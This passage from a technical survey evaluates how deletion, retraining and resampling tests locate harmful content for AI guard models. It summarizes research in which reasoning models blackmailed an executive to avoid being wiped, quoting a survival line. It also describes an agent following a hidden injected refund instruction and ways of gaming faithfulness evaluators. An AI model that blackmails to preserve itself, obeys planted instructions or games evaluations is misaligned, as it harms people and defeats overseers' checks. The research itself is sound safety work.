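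Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, each equally likely, and a perfect method masks the object every time. The remaining pixels contain no information about the side, but the mask's position provides the one bit needed to answer.

| How the tester fills the gap | Remaining pixels | Mask alone | Added by the mask | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
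| Background that hides the gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the removed areas are filled with grey, the new classifier can label every picture correctly even though the object is gone from all of them. ROAR would then give a perfect method the worst possible result.

Rong and colleagues measured the problem on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. A network trained on the masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

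ROAD ("remove and debias") replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the gap harder to see. With fixed-colour filling, removing the most important pixels first and removing the least important first gave unrelated rankings of eight methods (a correlation of −0.01). With ROAD's filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining made little difference to the rankings once the gaps were less visible, so ROAD skips it, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from about 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

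Removed words can't be replaced by averaging their neighbours in this way. The closest equivalent for text is infilling, which can put the harm back or add safety advice.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tested how far ROAR's results can be from the truth. They added increasing amounts of noise to a good importance map, so they knew the correct ranking of the resulting maps in advance. For Grad-CAM maps on one image dataset, ROAR almost exactly reversed this ranking when they removed the most important pixels first (a correlation of 0.99, where −1 would have been perfect). It ranked the maps correctly when they removed the least important pixels first.

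They did not run ROAR on text. But deletion without retraining ranked the noisy versions correctly on sentences from film reviews. The problem that retraining solves may therefore be smaller in short texts than in pictures.

### Better scores without better explanations

A method can also improve its ROAR score without revealing anything more about the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from. Let *Z* stand for the model and the explanation method, *A* for the importance map of a picture *X*, and *Ã* for the same map after processing that uses only the map. Then

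*I*(*Z*; *Ã* | *X*) ≤ *I*(*Z*; *A* | *X*)

so the processed map never reveals more about the model than the original map did.

Song and colleagues blurred importance maps and tested them with ROAR, where lower average accuracy in the retrained classifier counts as a better score. A standard blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a different filter did so in 74. ROAD was no more resistant to filtering, with counts of 78 and 76. Many of the differences were small.

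The likely reason is that a blurred map removes solid patches, and removing these destroys more information than removing scattered pixels. On photographs of birds, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained classifier with 71% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28%. Neither removal used any information about the model.

Song and colleagues also prove that the score can improve when the map loses all its information about the model. In their example, there are two random yes-or-no features, and the label is always equal to the first. A map that depends on the model may mark either feature, and if it marks the second, removing that feature leaves the label easy to predict. A map that always marks the first feature contains no information about the model, yet it gets a perfect ROAR score.

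The experiments used only images. The same bias seems likely in text, where a reader can often guess scattered missing words but not a whole missing sentence. If so, ROAR would give higher scores to methods that mark whole sentences than to methods that mark single words, even if both described the scorer equally well.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object that ROAR either removes a pixel entirely or leaves it alone, so two methods that pick the same pixels get the same result even if they assign those pixels different importance scores. GOAR instead shifts each input gradually against its importance scores, uses a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) to make the result realistic again, and then retrains. In an artificial test, GOAR could tell correct importance scores from noisy ones, but ROAR and ROAD could not.

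This objection matters less for text, because a tester can't remove a tenth of a sentence's meaning. Park and colleagues themselves accept pixel removal when the aim is only to rank pixels.

### Training the deployed scorer to cope with gaps

Many of these problems arise because the tester trains a new model on inputs with gaps placed using an explanation method. Random gaps have no connection with the label, so a model trained on them can't learn to predict the label from the gaps' position. Zheng and colleagues fine-tune a single copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs and use it to evaluate every method. This takes less compute than ROAR, but the copy still isn't the deployed classifier.

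Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, remove that difference by deploying the model they trained on masked text. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they pick a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens. The finished model classifies ordinary text, and a tester can run deletion tests on it directly.

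They tried this with RoBERTa on 16 datasets, and performance on intact text did not drop. They also compared the model's internal activity on masked test texts with its activity on randomly masked ones. Only the models trained on text with gaps consistently treated masked text as familiar.

Leave-one-out worked well on these models. On sentences from film reviews, the area between its curve and the random curve was 51.6, compared with 31.8 for Integrated Gradients. A much longer search for the most damaging order of removal reached only 56.4. The comparison favors leave-one-out, because the evaluation masks tokens just as leave-one-out does. Madsen and colleagues did not run leave-one-out on normally trained models, so we can't tell how much the training on gaps helped.

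The models needed roughly twice as many passes through the training data. On two artificial reasoning tasks, up to three of five training runs with the larger RoBERTa were unstable. The method also relies on RoBERTa's earlier training with mask symbols, which most current guards lack. An outside auditor can't use it unless the developer has already trained the guard this way. MCal, which only corrects the scorer's outputs, takes less compute and works on an existing model. Explanation methods may also be able to get undeservedly good scores from a model trained on random gaps, as they can with a similar evaluator called EVAL-X.

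### What retraining would do to a guard model

None of these experiments used a guard model. How the methods would work on one is a matter of reasoning, not evidence.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled replies, half of them unsafe. They use leave-one-out drops to find the most harmful sentence in each unsafe reply, replace it with a mask symbol, and leave the safe replies alone. If the labels stay the same, a new guard trained on this data can be right every time by flagging any reply that contains a mask symbol. Seeing no drop in accuracy, the developer might wrongly conclude that the masked sentences had nothing to do with the harm.

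Masking a sentence in every reply removes this clue but leaves others. For example, a reply to a question about dosage is suspicious if it never mentions a dose. If the developer ranks sentences by how much they support the correct label, masking will remove safety warnings from the safe replies and leave them in the unsafe ones. The new guard could then learn to treat a safety warning as a sign that a reply is unsafe.

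Keeping the labels also makes some of them false, as with MCal's training target. The medicine reply is harmless without its two dose sentences, so labelling it "unsafe" would train the guard to raise false alarms.

The developer could relabel the edited replies instead, but then someone has to decide whether each one is still harmful. Anyone who can do that reliably already knows whether deleting the sentence removed the harm, which is what the test was supposed to find out. If the guard under test does the relabelling, its mistakes end up in the new training data. High accuracy would also no longer distinguish good deletions from bad ones, because a new guard could correctly call the edited replies safe after a good deletion and unsafe after a bad one.

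Random masking with the original labels keeps the gaps from giving the guard a clue, but it changes the meaning of the score, which becomes an estimate of how likely the full reply was to be unsafe, given the part the guard can see. If 30% of the training replies with a similar prompt and similar harmless sentences were unsafe, the medicine reply should score about 0.30 with both dose sentences masked. The ordinary guard gave it 0.05. The fall from 0.96 to 0.30 is a reasonable measure of how much evidence the dose sentences supplied. But a developer who wants to know whether the edited reply is safe to send needs a guard that judges only the remaining text.

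The amount of computation is another obstacle. Ranking sentences by leave-one-out takes 440,000 runs of the guard for 40,000 training replies of ten sentences each. Testing five levels of removal, with five training runs at each level, then means training 25 new guards, and the random control requires another 25.

Retraining is more promising as a check on the training data. In one of the datasets that Madsen and colleagues used for Recursive ROAR, the classifier reads two sentences and decides how they are related. With every word of the main sentence masked, RoBERTa still scored 71%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common answer, because the other sentence revealed so much about the answer. A guard developer could mask every reply completely and train on the prompts alone. If accuracy stayed high, the labels would be predictable without the replies, and a guard trained on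 that data could learn to judge only the prompt, as the early guard of Lenin and colleagues did. This check needs only a few training runs and no ranking.

It still doesn't measure whether a method is right about an individual reply, and neither does ROAR, which gives one accuracy figure for a whole dataset. A method that picks the right sentence in 90 of every 100 harmful replies may get an excellent score, but that score doesn't indicate whether the medicine reply is one of the 90 or one of the other ten.

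## Deleting a finished sentence versus regenerating what follows it

Deleting sentence 2 of the medicine reply ("You can take twelve a day") leaves sentence 3 ("A dozen daily is fine for any adult") unchanged, so the deletion can't show whether sentence 2 led the model to write sentence 3.

Text written after a passage can also preserve that passage's effect when a tester changes it. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited statements about a file's state in an AI agent's finished reasoning, then let the agent choose its next command. The edits changed whether the agent moved the file in only one of dozens of paired test cases. The agent had already written its plan, so the experiment tested how an agent uses finished reasoning, not how it arrives at a plan.

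The alternative is to have the model generate the text again from sentence 2 onward. Researchers call this regeneration or resampling, and each new continuation a rollout.

### Resampling from one sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, designed a test of this kind for chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write before they answer. For a sentence *S*<sub>*i*</sub>, it works as follows:

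1. Keep the text up to and including *S*<sub>*i*</sub>, let the model finish it 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the text just before *S*<sub>*i*</sub> and let the model write on 100 times. Each rollout now has a new sentence, *T*<sub>*i*</sub>, in place of *S*<sub>*i*</sub>.
3. Drop the rollouts in which *T*<sub>*i*</sub> means much the same as *S*<sub>*i*</sub>.
4. Measure how far the answers in the remaining rollouts differ from those in step 1.

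The formula is

importance(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(*A*′ | *T*<sub>*i*</sub> ≉ *S*<sub>*i*</sub>) ‖ *p*(*A*)]

where *A* is the final answer with *S*<sub>*i*</sub> in place, *A*′ is the answer after resampling, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same measure that the formula for missingness bias uses.

For the test to work on a harmful reply, the tester should score only the text after sentence 2. Sentence 2 is dangerous in itself, so every rollout that keeps it is harmful whatever comes next. The table shows two invented cases with the same finished reply, and so the same leave-one-out drop for each sentence.

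| What led to sentence 3 | Later text gives a dangerous dose, sentence 2 kept | Later text gives a dangerous dose, sentence 2 replaced | Importance of sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 2 | 90% | 10% | 1.76 |
| The user's message | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The first importance score is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) = 1.76. KL divergence doesn't show the direction of a change, so the score would also be 1.76 if sentence 2 had made a dangerous dose less likely by the same amount. With only two outcomes, the difference in percentages is easier to read.

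Bogdan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek on ten maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect chain of thought for each. Sentences containing plans or doubts about earlier steps affected the answer more than sentences containing recalled facts or calculations. The pattern was similar in a smaller model.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. Calculations mattered most by that measure. The methods give different results because a calculation can be the predictable result of an earlier plan. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. The share of rollouts that reached the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. Forcing an answer at that point didn't reveal the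 change because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

The same paper also compares resampling with a test that leaves the later text fixed. Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The average correlation between these effects and the effects of resampling on later sentences was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this correlation substantial, since resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects that blocking attention leaves out. Even so, the agreement is too weak for a fixed-text test to replace resampling.

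### Removed ideas that come back

When a model regenerates text after a sentence is removed, it may express the same idea a few lines later. Suppose resampling replaces "You can take twelve a day" with "Follow the label", but the next sentence is "Up to twelve is fine". Because the idea is still there, the original sentence will look less important than it was.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in a study of simulated blackmail. They adapted an Anthropic scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The emails reveal that an executive, Kyle, plans to wipe the assistant at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. They tested four openly available reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence.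 A judge model sorted the responses into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

They measured how stubbornly an idea returns, which they call its resilience:

1. Resample from the sentence's position.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough to count as the same idea, add one to the score and resample from there.
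4. Stop when nothing in the new text is close enough, or after a set number of rounds.

They also defined a stricter measure of importance, which uses only rollouts where the idea never returns:

importance++(*S*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *D*<sub>KL</sub>[*p*(*A*′ | *T*<sub>*j*</sub> ≉ *S*<sub>*i*</sub> for every *j* ≥ *i*) ‖ *p*(*A*)]

Under the ordinary measure, all kinds of sentences looked about equally important. Under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, scored higher. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If a response were equally likely to be blackmail or not, a divergence that small would mean a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points in the probability of blackmail, too little to detect with 100 rollouts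 of a single sentence. Self-preservation sentences also had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds.

The models blackmailed Kyle about as often without the sentence about survival, even though a reader would probably blame that sentence for the blackmail and a harm scorer might well flag it too. So the most alarming sentence in a text isn't necessarily the one that causes the harmful action.

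The high score for planning is less surprising. The stricter measure keeps only rollouts in which the plan never returns, and a model that never mentions a blackmail plan is unlikely to carry one out, so the selection itself produces some of the effect. If talk of survival usually went with blackmail, the same selection would probably inflate the score for self-preservation too, which makes the low self-preservation score more convincing.

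Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation motivates the models. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so a model could still have acted to avoid the wipe without writing about survival. The result applies only to the sentences about survival, and it comes from one scenario.

Sometimes no single sentence drives the outcome. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought in which the model reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, so a search for one sentence responsible for the wrong answer would have found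 little in most of these chains.

### Sentences the model would not have written

The choice of replacement for a deleted sentence also matters when regenerating what follows. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy if not. To compare the two, they inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or came from other chains of thought. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

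Inserting off-policy sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, while inserting on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. The table shows how the reasoning continued immediately after each insertion.

| Source of the inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
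| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Resampled on the spot | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |

The models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often, but they changed their plans at nearly the same rate for every source. Since the off-policy edits hardly affected the final decision, many of the plan changes that followed them probably didn't last. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues explain that unfamiliar text triggers error correction, in which the model ignores or overwrites a sentence as "not me" or "not relevant".

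Later evidence fits "not relevant" better than "not me". *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models by warning them that their reasoning might have been altered and asking whether it had. The models did only slightly better than chance, and no better on their own reasoning than on another model's. When told that one step had been deleted or paraphrased, they found the right place in fewer than 10% of cases. They found an inserted step that was irrelevant to the problem in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. These results don't rule out the "not me" explanation, because a model may still react to an edit it can't report.

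This is mildly reassuring for testers who only delete sentences, since the models rarely detected deletions. It is more worrying for those who use neutral replacements or infills from a different language model, since both are usually off-policy. If the tester replaces "You can take twelve a day" with a stock sentence and regenerates the rest, the model may return to the dangerous dose, making sentence 2 look unimportant. Letting the same model write the replacement avoids this. User turns, such as those Subramanian and colleagues replaced before rerunning conversations, pose a different problem because the model never writes them.

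### Harmless text that leads to harm

Text that leads to harm may be harmless itself. Qwen3Guard's developers ran into this problem when labelling training data for the version that checks each token as it arrives. They had responses labelled unsafe as a whole but needed to find where each one became unsafe. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, they cut each response after every token, had several language models continue the text from each cut, and classified the completed responses. If at least 85% of those from a given cut were unsafe or controversial, they flagged the text up to that token.

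The method flagged some harmless openings, because the models often went on to write something harmful whatever the last token was. The developers therefore added another check. A large language model judged the opening by itself, with instructions not to predict what came next. The response counts as unsafe from the first token at which both checks agree. This invented example applies the rule to the medicine reply:

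| Text so far | Unsafe continuations | Judge's verdict on this text alone | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is a common painkiller. You can take | 90% | Safe | Safe |
| It is a common painkiller. You can take twelve a day. | 97% | Unsafe | Unsafe |

The 90% in the top row shows that a dangerous reply was already likely before the model named a dose. An auditor who wants to know why the model gave dangerous advice should therefore look at the text before the dose or at the prompt, while a developer who wants to cut the dangerous words needs the row below.

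These labels are of limited use for locating what makes a reply harmful. Every token after the boundary gets the unsafe label too, so "Store it dry" would count as unsafe in the medicine reply. Since several models wrote the continuations, the percentages describe how language models in general would continue the opening, not how the original model would have.

In a test on 813 responses, the trained guard's first flag fell in the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm in nearly 86% of cases. But *NExT-Guard* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard tended to flag too early, before the first unsafe token, on 300 responses with clearly marked unsafe passages. The different texts may explain part of the gap. Measuring by sentence rather than by token may also contribute, because a flag can come several tokens too early and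 still fall in the right sentence.

A scorer may raise an early alarm by design. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which scores unfinished text by how harmful its likely continuations are. If deleting a segment causes a large drop in this kind of score, the segment could have been harmful itself or could have made later harm more likely, and the drop alone doesn't show which.

### Reruns with nothing changed

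Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a rerun can end differently even if the tester changes nothing. This is a particular problem when testing early sentences and steps. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund, looks up the order, decides to refund it, and does so. If the tester reruns the agent from the lookup, it makes the decision again and may choose differently, so the harmless lookup appears to matter.

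Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step at which a rerun still significantly changes the outcome. In the refund example, that is the decision, not the step that issues the money. The rule identified the decisive step in an artificial three-step example with a known answer, a much easier case than a real agent. *Thought Anchors* avoids the problem by rerunning the model with and without the sentence, so the model makes its later decisions again in both conditions and only the sentence differs.

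Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use a similar control, which they call a placebo. They restore a failed agent run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the action there, and let the agent continue five times. Then they repeat the procedure with the original action:

causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

Canale and Soulis began with 78 failures that agents had repeated on at least two of three fresh attempts. The control led them to exclude 16 of these, because the agent succeeded in more than a fifth of the reruns with its original action. They also note that a successful repair may not identify the earliest cause. Adding "never take more than four" after the dangerous sentence might stop the model from repeating the dose, but the model didn't write that sentence because the warning was missing.

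*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies regeneration to search agents, deleting one of ten documents at a step and replaying the search from there. It mainly finds that how useful a document seems on its own doesn't predict its effect on the rest of the search. It attributes every later difference to the missing document, which is justified only if replaying the search with all ten documents gives the original result.

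Regeneration also makes it hard to trace an effect step by step. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment on agents that navigate websites. After researchers removed an agent's first chosen action from its options and reran the agent, the original and new runs chose the same next action only 28% of the time. The pages they had reached shared about half their words. The tester can still compare how the runs end, but no longer has matching steps along the way.

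### A cheaper method that keeps the text

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise called AttriCoT in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It deletes each earlier sentence in turn, leaves the later text in place, and measures how much the model's probability of producing each later sentence drops. A linear model then turns these changes into importance scores. A prompt and response totaling 40 sentences require about 41 model runs and no newly generated text.

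AttriCoT predicted the behavior of four reasoning models on five sets of problems better than the masking method from *Thought Anchors* did. Wei and colleagues didn't compare AttriCoT with resampling, which they regard as describing the range of texts a model could have written rather than explaining one particular text, as AttriCoT does.

In the medicine reply, deleting sentence 2 might make the exact wording of sentence 3, "A dozen daily is fine for any adult", much less likely. But if the model regenerated the rest of the reply without sentence 2, it might write "Twelve is a normal dose" instead. AttriCoT would correctly show that sentence 2 influenced the wording of sentence 3, but a tester could wrongly conclude that the reply would have been safe without sentence 2.

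### What resampling requires

Macar and colleagues name the amount of computation as the main limitation of regeneration, and they consider the method better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. The chains of thought in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 rollouts per sentence means about 14,400 for one chain, many of them thousands of tokens long. Leave-one-out deletion would take 145 runs of a scorer for the same chain. A four-sentence reply would need only a few hundred short rollouts.

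The tester also needs a way to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Both papers use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning, and count two sentences as different if their similarity is below the median. *Thought Anchors* takes the median over pairs of original and resampled sentences, so about half of all pairs count as different by definition, however similar they are. A general measure of similarity may also fail to separate safe sentences from harmful ones. "You can take four a day" is nearly the same sentence as "You can take twelve a day", so the filter could easily discard the safe version as a repeat. Asking a judge whether each new sentence recommends more than four tablets would work better here.

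The filter leaves few rollouts when the earlier text almost determines the next sentence. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts remain. If all 100 rollouts repeat the dangerous dose, the tester learns that the model was very likely to give that dose, but not how the output would have continued without it.

Outcomes also have to vary. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and Macar and colleagues chose prompts with mixed answers for a related study of job applications. If a model gives dangerous advice in every rollout, no matter which sentence the tester replaces, every sentence has an importance of zero. That is correct if the prompt alone is enough to cause the harm, but the reply could also contain several sentences that are each enough to cause it. Published results may therefore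 overstate the influence of single sentences when the model's behavior is nearly certain.

Finally, the tester needs the model that wrote the text, with the original prompt and settings, and a way to make it continue from a chosen point. Napa and colleagues had to leave out the leading proprietary models because their developers don't let outsiders supply the beginning of a chain of thought. An outside auditor who has only the finished reply can still run a deletion test with any guard, but resampling with a different model would show what that model would write next, which may differ from what the original would write.

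## Checking a localization against independent evidence

Using the size of a leave-one-out drop to show that leave-one-out works is circular. Suppose a tester runs it on a reply of 40 sentences, picks the sentence with the largest drop, and presents the size of that drop as proof. For a single segment, necessity is the leave-one-out drop, so the tester has used the same number to choose the sentence and to evaluate the choice. The chosen sentence would score highest whether the scorer was responding to harm or to a stray word.

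Picking the largest drop also exaggerates it. Suppose none of the 40 sentences affects the score, and each measured drop contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest drop will be about 0.04 on average. Measuring the chosen sentence's drop again from scratch removes this inflation, but the evidence still comes from the same scorer.

### A scorer that recognizes the test

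High necessity scores can even come from random highlights. Hsia and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a wrapper to a BERT classifier of film reviews. The wrapper contains a detector, itself a BERT model, which they trained to tell intact reviews from edited ones. It also works out which label the highlighted words supported. What the wrapper returns depends on what it detects:

| Detected input | Output |
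|---|---|
| Intact review | The original classifier's probabilities |
| Highlighted words alone | Confidence of 1 in the predicted label |
| Review without the highlighted words | Confidence of 0 in the predicted label |

If the classifier's confidence on the intact review is *c*, necessity can't exceed *c*, and sufficiency (with the sign that makes higher better) can't exceed 1 − *c*. A perfect detector reaches both limits. The actual detectors were right on 85% to 94% of film reviews, which was enough for these results:

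| How the words were chosen | Necessity, original classifier | Necessity, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions and highlights for the intact reviews stayed the same. Even so, random highlights with the wrapper scored far higher than LIME's highlights without it. On two other datasets, the wrapper lowered the classifier's F1 by up to 1.5 points, presumably because the detector misclassified some intact texts as edited.

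A developer could produce something like this wrapper by accident. Suppose they fine-tune a guard to show large drops when harmful sentences are missing. The guard could easily meet that target by treating any gap as a sign of safety. It might give the full medicine reply 0.96 and any version with a mask symbol 0.05. Every sentence, including "Store it dry", would then have a drop of 0.91.

Deleting a harmless sentence of similar length exposes this crude version. But a guard that had learned to recognize specifically the absence of alarming words could still pass that control. It would be safer to test such a guard with a removal rule that the developer didn't use in tuning, and to compare its score drops with those of a separate guard.

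Tuning the explanation method can also mislead. EVAL-X is an evaluator trained on randomly masked texts, so it can handle missing words. It predicts the correct label from the highlighted words alone. It was designed to catch explanations that merely encode the verdict, for example by highlighting a full stop for "positive" and a comma for "negative".

Hsia and colleagues got past EVAL-X with two methods. The first counts how often each word appears in training reviews of each label, then highlights the words in a review that most favour the predicted label. EVAL-X was right 83.7% of the time with ten highlighted words and 92.4% with 100, almost the same as the classifier on full reviews (92.5%). The second method searches for words that make EVAL-X give the desired label. With direct access to EVAL-X, a single word is enough. Without access, they trained four copies of their own and chose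 words by majority vote, which avoided detection once they highlighted at least 50 words.

The counting method would pick the same words for every classifier that gave the same verdict. Its words may look sensible, such as "awful" in a negative review, but they contain no information about how this classifier reached its verdict. A localizer for harmful replies could do the same by highlighting words that are common in unsafe text, without running the guard.

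### What human and model labels mark

Comparing the chosen segments with labels from people or other models avoids the circularity, as long as the labels mean what the tester thinks they do.

Early datasets of this kind covered social media. HateXplain (2021) contains posts from Twitter and Gab in which people marked the words and phrases behind their judgements. SemEval-2021 Task 5, a research competition, used character-by-character labels of toxic passages. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) note in *From Judgment to Interference* that such texts are mostly shorter than 200 words and differ from what language models write. These datasets also concern a different kind of harm from the medicine reply, which contains no insult or slur, so an annotator looking for toxic language would have nothing to mark.

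Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 prompts and replies with a label on every word. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. A program that identifies parts of speech then marks the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in the harmful sentences. In harmful replies to harmful prompts, this method marks 33% of the words. The method is crude, since in "You can take twelve a day" it would mark "take" and "day" but might skip "twelve", which is a numeral.

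They had also tried a form of deletion. They asked GPT-4o-mini to make harmful replies benign by removing as few words as possible, and counted the removed words as harmful. After checking the results by hand, they rejected this method as unreliable. One likely problem is that the smallest edit that makes a sentence benign isn't the same as the set of words that make it harmful. They also compared labelling methods by training a monitor on each set of labels. The monitor trained on content words judged whole replies best, with a macro F1 of 97.9%, against 92.8% for the one trained on deletion labels. These scores are evidence that the content-word labels train a good detector, but not that they mark the right words.

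Lenin and colleagues label only the onset, the first character of the earliest passage that makes a reply unsafe. In training, they treat everything from there on as unsafe, whether or not it is harmful. For their main training set, a judge quoted the first unsafe passage and a program located the quotation in the reply. They excluded replies from training when two judges disagreed.

The labels in TRACE are quotations that justify a verdict. Wu and colleagues had three language models judge each text and quote their evidence. They kept a quotation if the model that gave it agreed with the majority verdict and the quoted words appeared in the text. When no valid quotation was left, people labelled the text. One quotation can be enough to justify an "unsafe" verdict, so a second harmful passage may go unmarked.

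The four newer sets of labels, including MTAG-Bench from Subramanian and colleagues, would treat the medicine reply very differently:

| Labels | What they would mark in the medicine reply | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|
| FineHarm | Content words in sentences 2 and 3 | None |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Everything from sentence 2 on, including "Store it dry" | None |
| TRACE | A quotation from sentence 2, sentence 3 or both | Kappa of 0.84 between people and the benchmark's labels, on 1,000 items |
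| MTAG-Bench | Nothing, because it marks only user turns | Kappa of 0.76 between two people on whether there was essential evidence |

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Wu and colleagues don't specify whether their figure covers the quotations or only the verdicts. None of the four gives a separate figure for how closely people agree on the exact words, so it's unclear how high a perfect localizer would score. The guards' overlap with TRACE's quotations is low partly because some guards explain their verdicts in their own words, which reduces overlap even when they interpret the text correctly.

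The scoring measure has to match the type of label. If the label marks only where the harm begins, a tester should check whether the top-ranked sentence contains that point. Counting every later token as correct would give a method credit for choosing a later sentence such as "Store it dry".

A clear mismatch with human labels can show that the deletion test and the classifier together failed to find the harm, but not which of the two was at fault. In the sentences that Balkır and colleagues used, the deletion test singled out "Muslims" instead of the insult because the classifier was at fault.

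### Harm planted at a known place

Planting harm at a known point in a reply locates it more exactly than asking someone to find it. For their corrective training data, Lenin and colleagues had a model write a safe opening and a harmful continuation as separate pieces, so they knew where the harm began. About half of the 53,282 unsafe replies in this set open with safe text, compared with 2.2% in their main training set. Each unsafe reply also has a safe counterpart that answers the same prompt with similar wording and length.

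They used these replies to train their guard and didn't run deletion tests. But the held-out pairs on which they tested their early guard would suit such a test well. It could go like this:

1. Score both replies in the pair. If the scores are about the same, stop, because the scorer isn't registering the difference that the test is supposed to locate.
2. Run leave-one-out on the unsafe reply, and record whether the sentence with the largest drop comes from the planted passage.
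3. Compare the success rate with chance. If the harm is in one of eight sentences, a random choice finds it 12.5% of the time.
4. Repeat the test with the harm stated twice, and again with the harm split between two sentences.

The score comparison distinguishes a bad scorer from a bad localization method, which human labels alone can't do. The early guard was judging the prompt, so it would probably have failed at this step for most pairs. The repeats matter because a single harmful sentence is the easiest case for leave-one-out.

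A guard can recognize planted text by its style. In an early version of the corrective data, the safe and unsafe twins came from different models. A guard trained on them got 88% of the held-out pairs right, but its average F1 on six ordinary benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognize which model wrote the text, and they now have one model write both twins. A deletion test needs the same precaution. Another useful check is to plant a harmless sentence from the same source and confirm that deleting it lowers the guard's score only slightly.

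### MTAG-Bench

In September 2026, Subramanian and colleagues published an unusually wide set of checks, combining human labels, matched deletions, regeneration and outside guards. Their benchmark, MTAG-Bench, concerns which user turns led a model to a harmful reply. People can also judge this, so the benchmark tests how well deletion finds those turns, but it provides no evidence about which sentences of a reply are harmful.

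The benchmark contains 4,167 conversations, almost all synthetic. Its core is 1,217 unsafe conversations and 1,217 benign ones, with about nine user turns each. In some, a model wrote each user turn in response to the previous answer. In the rest, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 wrote all the user turns in advance. Another 587 benign conversations use alarming language to test for false alarms.

The researchers assigned the evidence labels by replacing user turns or spans with neutral text, such as a request to summarize the discussion, and replaying the conversation. They counted a drop of at least 0.40 in a judge's unsafe score as strong evidence. They discarded any trial in which an unedited rerun didn't exactly reproduce the original conversation, so random variation between runs can't explain the drops.

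Of the 1,217 unsafe conversations, 632 (52%) contained a span with a strong effect, six had only a weak one, and 579 had none. The paper's appendix doesn't break down the reasons for these 579, but it describes several limits on the search. For conversations written by the GPT models, the search covered at most four user turns and six spans. Some trials failed because the rerun didn't match or the conversation became too long. Replacing one span at a time also misses redundant requests.

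Some of these conversations may not have been unsafe at all. Two people independently read all 182 unsafe conversations in the test set, without knowing which group each belonged to:

| | Strong span found (95) | No span found (86) |
|---|---|---|
| Both judged it at least partly unsafe | 80 (84.2%) | 36 (41.9%) |
| Only one did | 7 | 10 |
| Neither did | 8 | 40 |

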